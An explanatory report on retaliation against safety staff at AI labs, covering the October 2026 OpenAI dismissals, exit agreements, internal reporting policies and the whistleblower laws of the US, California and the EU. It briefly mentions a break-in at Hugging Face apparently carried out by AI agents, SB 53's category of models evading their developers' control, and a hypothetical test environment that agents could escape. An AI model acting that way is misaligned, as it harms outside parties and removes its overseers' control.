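Critics condemned the firings before the researchers had given their account. On 1 October, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe." The word "whistleblower" is an awkward fit for the three researchers. Their main defence is that OpenAI had authorised their contact with outsiders, and an employee who briefs an auditor at the company's request is doing their job. Their public posts and internal campaigning fit the definition better, because they were warning people who might act on a danger. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that they believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, which makes those warnings the alleged cause of their firing.

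Colleagues care less about the label than about the lesson they draw. "Raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next," Wang wrote to those still at the company. Someone who believes OpenAI's account could conclude only that employees should get permission in writing and keep every message. But until the company says which rule the three broke, cautious employees cannot know what to avoid, and the easiest course is to stop talking to outsiders altogether. The phone inspections also discourage outside contact. A personal phone used to be the obvious way to contact a regulator or a journalist without the employer knowing, but staff who have heard that the security team may ask to look through it will trust it less. Even if they are free to refuse, doing so during a leak inquiry makes them look guilty.

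### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about his decision to dismiss "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. OpenAI had by then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and they asked it to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place. Their 11 sets of questions included what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

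The same day, OpenAI said it had replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring systems, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. If the replay was realistic, better monitoring could have prevented the break-in. The two employees had argued roughly this months before it happened.

The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November. The press does not seem to have reported any reply from OpenAI. Unlike a committee subpoena, a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, so the company could ignore it or answer in general terms. Casar was not neutral, since he had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI. No independent body is publicly known to have reviewed the dismissals.

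### Critics who resigned

Other AI lab employees have criticised their companies just as sharply and are not known to have faced retaliation. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

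Earlier critics of OpenAI also left voluntarily. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) reported the exit of Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, who later founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

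Critics who resign before speaking out remove most of a company's power to retaliate. The company can no longer fire them, and a lawsuit over general opinions would be weak and would draw attention to those opinions. Its remaining leverage is mostly contractual, such as the exit agreements that threatened Daniel Kokotajlo's equity. These critics also mostly gave judgements about their employers, which don't reveal model designs. If Robinson's former employer sued him for calling its culture broken, it would have trouble identifying a secret he had disclosed.

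Critics who resign also avoid an argument about whether they committed misconduct. OpenAI's reply to Robinson dealt with its safety controls, while the debate about Korbak, Wang and Balesni has largely been about phones, emails and trust. But people who resign lose their access, and Korbak could not have helped METR investigate the break-in if he had resigned in June.

These resignations do not prove that criticism is safe. People can choose when to resign, perhaps after selling shares or finding another job. Employees who feared punishment may have left quietly, and the public would not know about them.

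### Whether dismissal costs a researcher much

Some people argue that AI researchers have little to fear because other employers would hire them. Several careers fit this argument. After OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Izmailov later joined Anthropic, and Kim runs a think tank. Few of the fraud whistleblowers in the earlier cases recovered so quickly, and the bankers whose termination notices stayed on their records did far worse.

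The jobs these people took next weaken the argument, though. Aschenbrenner, Kim and Brundage all went to work outside the frontier developers. They may have preferred to, but the same pattern would appear if labs quietly avoided hiring known critics, as the groups in Reuben and Stephenson's experiment did. Leike is the best evidence against such shunning, since a competitor hired him straight after he had criticised OpenAI in public. But he had resigned, and no one had accused him of leaking. Izmailov was accused of leaking and still got a job at a leading lab, but he is not known to have been a critic. Someone both accused of leaking and known as a critic would provide a better test, so Korbak, Wang and Balesni will be worth watching.

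The best-known cases also involve people with rare skills or a public following. Beiermeister worked on policy and Wang managed programmes, and companies that bid enormous sums for top researchers may not compete as hard for people with those skills. People who start a fund or a think tank also get more notice than someone who spends a year looking for work after a quiet dismissal.

Immigration status can make dismissal much more harmful. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer to sponsor the visa, change to another status or leave the country. Even in a strong job market, that is little time for a researcher who has to explain an accusation of mishandling secrets. A spouse's right to live and work in the country may depend on the same visa. A researcher in this position has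 good reason to keep quiet about a danger that a citizen would report.

Pay in shares creates a similar difference between colleagues. Someone dismissed one year into a four-year grant that vests evenly loses three-quarters of it. Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell, because employees often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. A researcher who sold millions of dollars of shares last year can afford to lose the job, while a new colleague with the same salary may have borrowed against shares they can't yet sell. Another lab might replace the lost grant to hire a famous researcher, but is less likely to do so for a junior one.

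The claim that researchers lose little is probably true of senior, well-known people who are citizens and have already sold some shares. It is a poor guide to the staff as a whole, including the junior staff who often run the tests and see the results first. Even well-known researchers can lose more than money. Balesni had been working on how to keep models monitorable across the industry, and a well-paid job elsewhere would not restore his access to OpenAI's newest model.

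### Threats and intimidation

The accounts of the October dismissals describe phone inspections, a confiscated badge and an escort from the building, but no violence or threats of violence. This is weak evidence that threats are rare in the industry, since someone who has been threatened may tell only the police.

The clearest public accusation of intimidation came from outside the labs. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law, accused OpenAI of intimidation (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner to deliver a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, among others. OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk, in which Encode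 had filed a brief, and wanted to know who was funding its critics. Serving a subpoena at someone's home is legal and fairly routine. But whatever its purpose, the demand for messages would have alarmed a former employee who had spoken to Calvin in confidence.

Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of violating copyright law, died in November 2024. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, but his family disputes that finding.

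### The OpenAI cases and the usual corporate sequence

The three OpenAI disputes share several steps with the cases at Theranos, Wirecard and Wells Fargo.

| Step | Aschenbrenner | Beiermeister | Korbak, Wang and Balesni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Internal, including the board | Internal | Internal, to outside evaluators and in public |
| Search for a source | A leak inquiry | None needed | A leak inquiry, with phone inspections |
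| Reporter treated as the problem | Yes, by his account | Unclear | Yes, by their account |
| Charge of misconduct or breach | Leaking | Sex discrimination | Mishandling sensitive information |
| Exit | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |
| Pursuit afterwards | None known | None known | None known beyond public statements |

The AI lab cases most resemble the fraud cases in the middle of the sequence, where an employee who raised a concern soon faces an accusation. At the last step, Theranos hired private investigators and threatened its former employees with lawsuits, but nothing comparable is publicly known in the AI lab cases. OpenAI praised the three researchers in its memo and accepted their recommendations, which Theranos never did for Tyler Shultz. A large company that needs to recruit safety researchers may have more to lose from pursuing former ones.

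In a genuine leak inquiry, a company would also look for the source, find a suspect, accuse that person of a breach and dismiss them, whether or not they had ever raised a concern. The sequence is therefore weaker evidence of retaliation here than at Wells Fargo, where the accusations had less to do with information.

The timing of a dismissal is even weaker evidence of retaliation here than usual, because raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, 90% of whom have recently raised a serious concern at any given time, and each year it dismisses 2% of the staff for reasons unrelated to anything they say. Over two and a half years it would dismiss five people, four or five of whom would have recently raised a concern. Each of them could sincerely suspect retaliation, and newspapers could report that a safety researcher had warned about a danger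 and then lost the job. The numbers are invented, but among people who raise concerns this often, most dismissals would come soon after a warning even without retaliation.

The three October cases came out of one inquiry, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence about OpenAI's behaviour. Together with the two earlier disputes, that makes three episodes at one company in two and a half years, all of them contested. They show that an AI lab can dismiss safety staff after they have raised concerns and give the public almost no explanation. They cannot show how often such warnings lead to punishment, or whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors. Its disputes may be better known because reporters watch it more closely and its former staff speak more freely.

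The most useful missing evidence is how many other OpenAI employees broke the same rules and kept their jobs. Some have probably used disappearing messages with outside researchers, or kept access to an account after they stopped needing it. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. The answer would be more informative if the company also disclosed how many rule-breakers stayed.

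## Contracts and internal reporting policies at AI labs

A company loses most of its power over critics who resign, but a contract can preserve some of it for years, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until May 2024. OpenAI and its main competitors also say they have internal policies for staff to report dangers, though most keep those policies private.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreement contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause and required former employees to keep the agreement itself secret. They could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign or later broke the terms. AIWI reports that OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. The terms may not have been legally valid, but few people would risk their equity to test that in court.

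The arrangement lasted so long partly because of its secrecy clause. People who had signed could not talk about it, so the public could hear of it only from someone who had refused to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years there working mainly on forecasting. On 11 May he wrote in an online comment that he had not signed the company's non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say.

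The news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Sam Altman said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to equity. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the threat.

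OpenAI's threat to cancel shares could have done harm even if, as the company stated, it never cancelled any. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of intimidation, a manager whose threat keeps everyone silent never has to carry it out. If nearly everyone signed and then kept quiet, OpenAI had almost nobody to punish.

OpenAI reversed its position within days of the press coverage, although Sayidali and colleagues think the law had given Kokotajlo little protection. The reversal was voluntary and did not bind other companies. In July 2024 it emerged that Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. One of Anthropic's co-founders said the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

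Meta still enforces a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Her book is not mainly about AI safety, but a Meta researcher who had signed a similar clause would have reason to think the company might enforce it against them too.

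### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, helped organise the Right to Warn letter of 4 June 2024. It asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
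3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could discuss risks publicly if they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would require the company to tolerate some breaches of confidentiality and doesn't specify who decides that the other channels have failed. The second principle would make the fourth less necessary, since employees who could report to a trustworthy independent body would have less reason to go to the press.

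OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to the anonymous hotline it had introduced that spring and to a safety committee it had set up about a week before the letter. Google did not respond to the press.

The signatories whose later careers are known have mostly done well. Neel Nanda, the only signatory who gave his name while working at a lab, still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Ziegler and William Saunders now work at Anthropic. This is some evidence against an industry blacklist. But the letter revealed no company secrets, and three eminent AI researchers endorsed it, so its signatories took a smaller risk than someone who publishes a failed safety test.

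In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's contracts violated Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede reports to the agency. The Office of Senator Warren (2024) listed the disputed terms in a letter to Altman. According to the whistleblowers, the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They said employees also had to keep the agreements secret and give up any whistleblower award.

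No SEC action on the complaint is publicly known. The agency may have closed the matter or may still be investigating, and it does not usually announce either. OpenAI's corrections would not have ruled out a penalty, because KBR paid one in 2015 even though it had changed its wording. The whistleblowers had argued that a penalty was needed despite the reforms, to deter other AI companies.

The complaint prompted questions from Congress. OpenAI told a group of senators on 31 July that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees. Warren's office then asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it. OpenAI is not known to have published those figures.

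### Why unsold shares give a longer hold than a salary

Private shares that an employee cannot yet sell can give an employer leverage over that person long after they have found another job and no longer depend on the employer's salary.

Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and has vested shares worth $2 million, roughly what Kokotajlo had at stake. If she leaves and needs six months to find a similar job, she loses $200,000 in pay, a tenth of what her shares are worth. Suppose also that the company arranges one sale a year, at which she may sell a quarter of her original holding, and that her contract lets it cancel any shares she hasn't sold if she criticises it. These are not OpenAI's actual terms.

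| Time since leaving | Pay at stake | Unsold shares, steady price | Unsold shares, price rising 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On leaving | $200,000 | $2 million | $2 million |
| After the first yearly sale | None | $1.5 million | $2.25 million |
| After the second | None | $1 million | $2.25 million |
| After the third | None | $0.5 million | $1.69 million |
| After the fourth | None | None | None |

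If the share price holds steady, she still has more than a year's salary at stake after three years. If it rises quickly, she has more to lose two years after leaving than on the day she left, even though she has sold half her shares. The most successful companies therefore have the strongest hold over former employees, and their systems may also be the most dangerous.

A promise not to cancel shares removes only part of this hold. A company that decides who may take part in each sale could still exclude a critic, leaving her with shares she could not sell. A better contract would guarantee former employees the same right to sell as current ones.

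Staff of listed companies are in a stronger position. Researchers at Google DeepMind or Meta can usually sell vested shares on the stock market, so if they leave, they mainly lose their unvested shares.

### What the companies' reporting policies cover

OpenAI has published its full whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic has published part of its own. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published none, although Google and Meta, in their codes of conduct, tell staff where to report problems and forbid retaliation. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. That is a weak reason, since prospective employees might want to read the policy before joining and outside experts could point out its gaps.

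The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has compared the labs' policies. AIWI has assessed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both groups want stronger protection and may judge the companies harshly, but they disagree often enough that each is a useful check on the other.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report misconduct or an "AI safety concern", which OpenAI defines as any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm. The policy's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and failure to follow the company's safety framework. The definition covers much more than fraud, and a concern can qualify even if no law was broken. Staff can go to the compliance team or use the hotline, which lets that team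 reply to anonymous reporters without learning who they are.

OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, investigators gather documents, interview people, and decide whether anyone broke a law or policy. For a safety concern, compliance staff and technical experts check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The process makes sense when informed people disagree about a risk, but it is much less helpful to an employee who believes that the right people had all the information and launched a dangerous model anyway.

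Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Staff report to the executive in charge of that framework and can do so anonymously through an outside provider. Anthropic also has a broader whistleblowing policy, which it has not published. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praises the company for acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems too generous, because California's SB 53 took effect two weeks later. A March 2026 update added reporting channels and an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The informal route could help junior staff, who may notice something odd without being sure that it breaks a rule.

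Meta has an unpublished complaints policy and was still developing a procedure for AI risks in mid-2026. The procedure would let staff report breaches of Meta's AI safety framework, anonymously if they wished, and every report would eventually reach the chief AI officer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Yes | In part | No, only Google's code of conduct | No, only a code of conduct | No |
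| Who may report | Staff, contractors and other workers | Staff and board members, apparently also research partners | Employees and extended workforce | Staff | Employees |
| On what | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Breaches of the safety framework | Breaches of Google's code | Breaches of law or the code; AI risks planned | Threats to public safety, among others |
| To whom | Managers, compliance, HR, legal, hotline | Executive in charge of the framework | Channels listed in the code | Channels listed in the code | Not public |
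| Anonymous reports on AI safety | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed | Planned | Not confirmed |
| Complaints about executives | No separate route in the policy | Another executive | Separate route, by Google's account | None found | None found |
| Regular case numbers | No | No | No | No | No |

The Future of Life Institute scored the policies from 0 to 10, using evidence up to early June 2026. Anthropic received 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The gaps between the top three mean little because of how the institute scored. It gave a zero wherever it found no information, and it counted companies' answers to its private survey, so Google could outscore OpenAI without publishing a policy. It also gave OpenAI a zero for anonymous two-way communication, which OpenAI's policy does provide.

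### Outside recipients, executives and enforcement

OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to regulators, police, Congress and other government bodies without telling the company first, but does not mention outside evaluators such as METR. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unauthorised communication channels as examples of misconduct. A researcher who messages an evaluator about a danger could therefore be breaking the policy, even though it encourages her to report the danger. OpenAI gave a similar reason for the dismissals of October 2026. In the European Union, according to the policy, the law may protect disclosures to the media or civil society in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

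In its answers to the institute's survey, OpenAI claimed to protect external disclosures broadly but specified only reports to government agencies. Anthropic and Google received full marks for protecting reports to outside safety bodies, but the institute scored safety bodies and regulators together, so those marks do not establish that an employee may brief METR without permission. AIWI interprets Anthropic's channel as open to evaluators, which would let an evaluator report a problem to Anthropic but would not let an Anthropic employee report one to the evaluator.

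Complaints about executives are the hardest for an internal system to handle, because the people accused may control the investigators. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no separate process for such complaints at OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute gave the company full marks on this point, probably because OpenAI said in the survey that staff could report to a board member or committee. The policy does not list the board as a place to report, and says only that the company may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations. An employee who has read only the policy would not know that they could report to the board directly.

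Under the version of Anthropic's reporting policy published in 2025, a complaint about the executive in charge of the safety framework goes to the company's president. That is better than sending it to the person accused, but the president is also an executive with an interest in the company's launches. Meta's planned procedure has a similar weakness if the complaint concerns the chief AI officer. An executive with a stake in a complaint may try to find out who made it, as Jes Staley did when he searched for the letter-writer at Barclays.

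A good policy may also be unenforceable. AIWI points out that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at any time, so a promise not to retaliate may add nothing to what the law requires. OpenAI could fix this by writing the promise into its employment contracts. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, but it found no right of appeal and no clear separation between the compliance team and executives.

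AIWI therefore advises insiders to see a lawyer before reporting anything serious internally. It notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. The danger is smaller than that figure suggests, because AIWI also reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first. Some of the gap between the two figures must arise because an employer cannot easily punish someone who has only contacted the SEC in secret. The advice is still sensible, since talking to a lawyer is a small burden compared with losing a career.

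### Confidentiality and narrower ways to protect it

AI companies have serious reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a training technique, a foreign government could steal a model's weights, and a criminal could exploit a security flaw before the company fixed it. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

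Some people outside the companies share part of this concern. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety organisations. An employee cannot easily judge how well such an organisation guards its files. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That is only about 12 a year among thousands of companies, but the theft of a leading model could do far more harm than most of those incidents did.

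None of this justifies a non-disparagement clause. Kokotajlo refused to sign one and still had to keep OpenAI's secrets, because he had accepted a separate duty of confidentiality when he joined. The clause would have stopped him from calling the company reckless, a criticism that would not help anyone steal a model. OpenAI now says it uses such clauses only where both sides agree not to criticise each other. Even those deserve scrutiny, because companies often ask for them when settling a dispute, and a person with a retaliation claim may have the most to tell.

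Confidentiality clauses are easier to defend, but they can be narrower. A company could let any employee tell one named reviewer about a danger without asking permission, if the reviewer had signed a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues describe safeguards from other industries that would suit this arrangement. The company could vet reviewers, limit each one to certain files, record which files they opened, and show them the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. Model weights could stay on site. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers, but they may censor themselves if they think the company is listening. The access log would therefore have to record what the reviewer read without revealing who asked for the review.

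The companies already trust outsiders with some secrets. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let evaluators such as METR check its safety practices, and OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face break-in. But each company chose the timing and scope. An employee whose managers do not want a review needs a reporting channel she can use without their approval.

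AIWI offers a partial alternative, Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. It could help a researcher who wants to know whether a type of test is adequate. It would be less useful where the danger lies in a secret model design, as critics feared with Astra.

Publishing case numbers would reveal even less confidential information. Without describing any model, a company could disclose how many safety reports it received each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them later complained of retaliation. During a review with METR, Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its reporting channel, but no leading developer regularly publishes such figures. Employees would learn more from the number of retaliation complaints and the company's response to them than from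 the total number of reports, which depends on how afraid people are to report as well as how much misconduct there is.

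## Which laws protect an AI lab employee who reports a danger

A company can rewrite or ignore its own reporting policy, so an employee who fears retaliation needs to know which protections a court would enforce. Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco trains models and has no formal role in managing risk. She notices that an environment for testing AI agents has an open connection to the internet. Nothing has escaped yet. She tells her manager, who does nothing. She then tells a private evaluator and, finally, a state authority.

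Whether the company can lawfully dismiss her depends on whom she told, whether the flaw breaks a law, and where she works. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees, so any protection has to come from specific state and federal statutes, most of them written to address other problems.

### California's SB 53

California wrote SB 53 for AI labs, but its whistleblower chapter protects only some of their workers. A "covered employee" must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A member of a safety team would usually qualify, but an engineer who happens to find a flaw would not. The chapter also excludes contractors, including those who do red-teaming.

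A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, incident reports and honest statements, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

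The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the last two, but nobody has reported damage anywhere near that scale. A covered employee who had warned of it beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a much worse incident was foreseeable.

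SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists, private evaluators, or the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though it tells that office to set up a system through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. A safety researcher who used that system instead of the Attorney General's hotline would have to rely on another law for protection.

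Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. OpenAI promises less than this in its published policy for complaints about executives.

In court, SB 53 uses the contributing-factor standard and, like Sarbanes-Oxley, requires clear and convincing evidence from the employer. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. A judge can also issue an injunction before the case is decided if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. For a researcher on a visa, an early injunction could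 be worth more than damages several years later.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish required documents, report an incident or follow its own framework, or when it makes false statements. Only the Attorney General can seek these fines, and they do not apply to retaliation.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), dates a set of Assembly amendments to 5 September 2025, 24 days before the governor signed the bill. "Illusion" is a fair description for most staff, but it is too strong for members of a safety team, who gained a favourable burden of proof and quick access to a judge. Luskin (2025), in *California's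 New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises the law, but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

### California's general law and the published framework

The engineer's best protection in California is an older statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applies to employees in every industry. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It covers reports to a government agency, to a manager with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a law or regulation. The statute protects her even if she turns out to be wrong, and whether or not reporting is part of her job.

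SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. An open test environment is not illegal in itself, but if her employer promised in its framework to test dangerous models in isolation, the open connection to the internet may break state law, and section 1102.5 would then cover her report. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees outside its own definition of a covered employee.

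Her protection therefore depends on a document that her employer writes. The vaguer the framework, the fewer violations staff can report. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes xAI's framework as "barebones", with only cursory and general descriptions of how the company reduces risk. An xAI engineer with the same worry would find it harder to identify a broken promise. The rule may also give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

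Section 1102.5 also does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches trade-secret confidentiality. Federal law has partly filled that gap since 2016 by giving immunity from trade-secret liability to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

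### Laws that protect warnings of danger

Some statutes protect people who warn of a danger even when no one has broken a law. Most of them use the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which Congress wrote into the law for federal employees in 1978. Courts have had to decide how serious and how definite a danger must be.

In the best-known case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that short staffing was putting the public at risk, and her agency dismissed her. The appeals court that hears such cases considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was, and in 2010 it held that her warning about traffic safety on a busy parkway was protected. She got her job back the following year.

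Under this test, a researcher who says that advanced AI may one day escape human control has described something serious but not specific. The engineer is in a better position because she can point to a particular environment, an open connection and the date of the next test. If the model due for testing had already found unknown security flaws, the harm would also look fairly likely. She would find it hardest to establish what the agents could do once outside, because a small theft of data might not count as a danger to public safety.

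New York applies this test to private employers. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about a practice they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, which the engineer has done. They have two years to sue and can recover lost pay, plus punitive damages if the employer acted maliciously.

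Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois added wording similar to New York's in 2025. But an engineer in San Francisco generally can't use another state's employment law, even if her company has an office in that state.

Employees of federal contractors may already have more protection. Two statutes protect them, one covering contractors for the Defense Department and NASA and the other covering contractors for most civilian agencies. Both statutes cover reports of waste and mismanagement connected with a contract. They also list a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as a separate category, with no mention of the contract. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An employee of one of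 these companies could argue that the danger category covers a warning about any of its models.

A court might not agree. Rep. Burlison, who presented a bill to widen these laws, described the dangers as "related to a contract or grant", and a judge could infer that limit from the laws' purpose. Neither law covers work for intelligence agencies in the same way. Both also restrict who may receive the report, mainly to Congress, inspectors general, federal contract officials, law enforcement, courts, and people at the company who are responsible for handling misconduct.

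The House passed that bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, on 20 July 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). It would protect individual contractors as well as their employees, and people who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract. It would also void agreements that send these disputes to private arbitration, and bar officials from asking a company to punish a whistleblower. Newsroom America listed a Senate bill of the same name among the House's business for 30 November. A Senate bill normally reaches the House floor after the Senate has passed it, so this may be the proposal closest to becoming law, but there was no public sign by early December that it had been enacted.

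### When fraud law reaches an AI lab

The open connection could also be evidence of fraud if the company has lied about it. Suppose its executives told investors that all dangerous tests take place in sealed environments, and the engineer knows this is false. If the statement would matter to a reasonable investor, the engineer may be reporting securities fraud.

Sarbanes-Oxley would then protect an employee's report to her manager, but only if she worked for a listed company or one of its contractors. Staff at Google and Meta meet that condition. Employees of a private developer would gain this protection if the company listed its shares.

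Private companies can commit securities fraud, as Theranos did, because they sell shares to investors. If an employee of a private lab tells the SEC that the lab made false statements about safety, the Dodd-Frank Act can protect her from retaliation, and she might receive an award. The Act protects only people who report to the SEC, so a complaint to California's Attorney General alone would not qualify.

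The False Claims Act could apply if the company sold a model to the government and lied about how the model had been tested. The Act doesn't limit who can receive a report, so it could in theory cover even a conversation with a private evaluator, if that was part of an effort to stop the fraud. But an engineer who says only that an environment is unsafe could fail for the same reason Brook Jackson's complaints about a vaccine trial did.

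An employee who reports a danger may therefore get more protection by alleging that the company lied to investors about it. Protection then depends more on good legal advice than on good engineering, and this approach doesn't help staff at a company that has been honest about a reckless plan.

### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An employee in Dublin or Paris who reasonably believes that an open test environment breaches these duties can report it internally or go directly to a competent authority. One such authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties.

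The directive protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants, and colleagues who help the whistleblower. It also covers reports of breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. If the employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove it had a proper reason. In California, she would have to show that the report was a contributing factor.

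The directive protects an employee who goes public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, usually three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent. Quietly briefing a private evaluator is not publication, and the directive generally does not cover it, although national laws can give more protection. The directive also may not cover a danger that the AI Act does not address.

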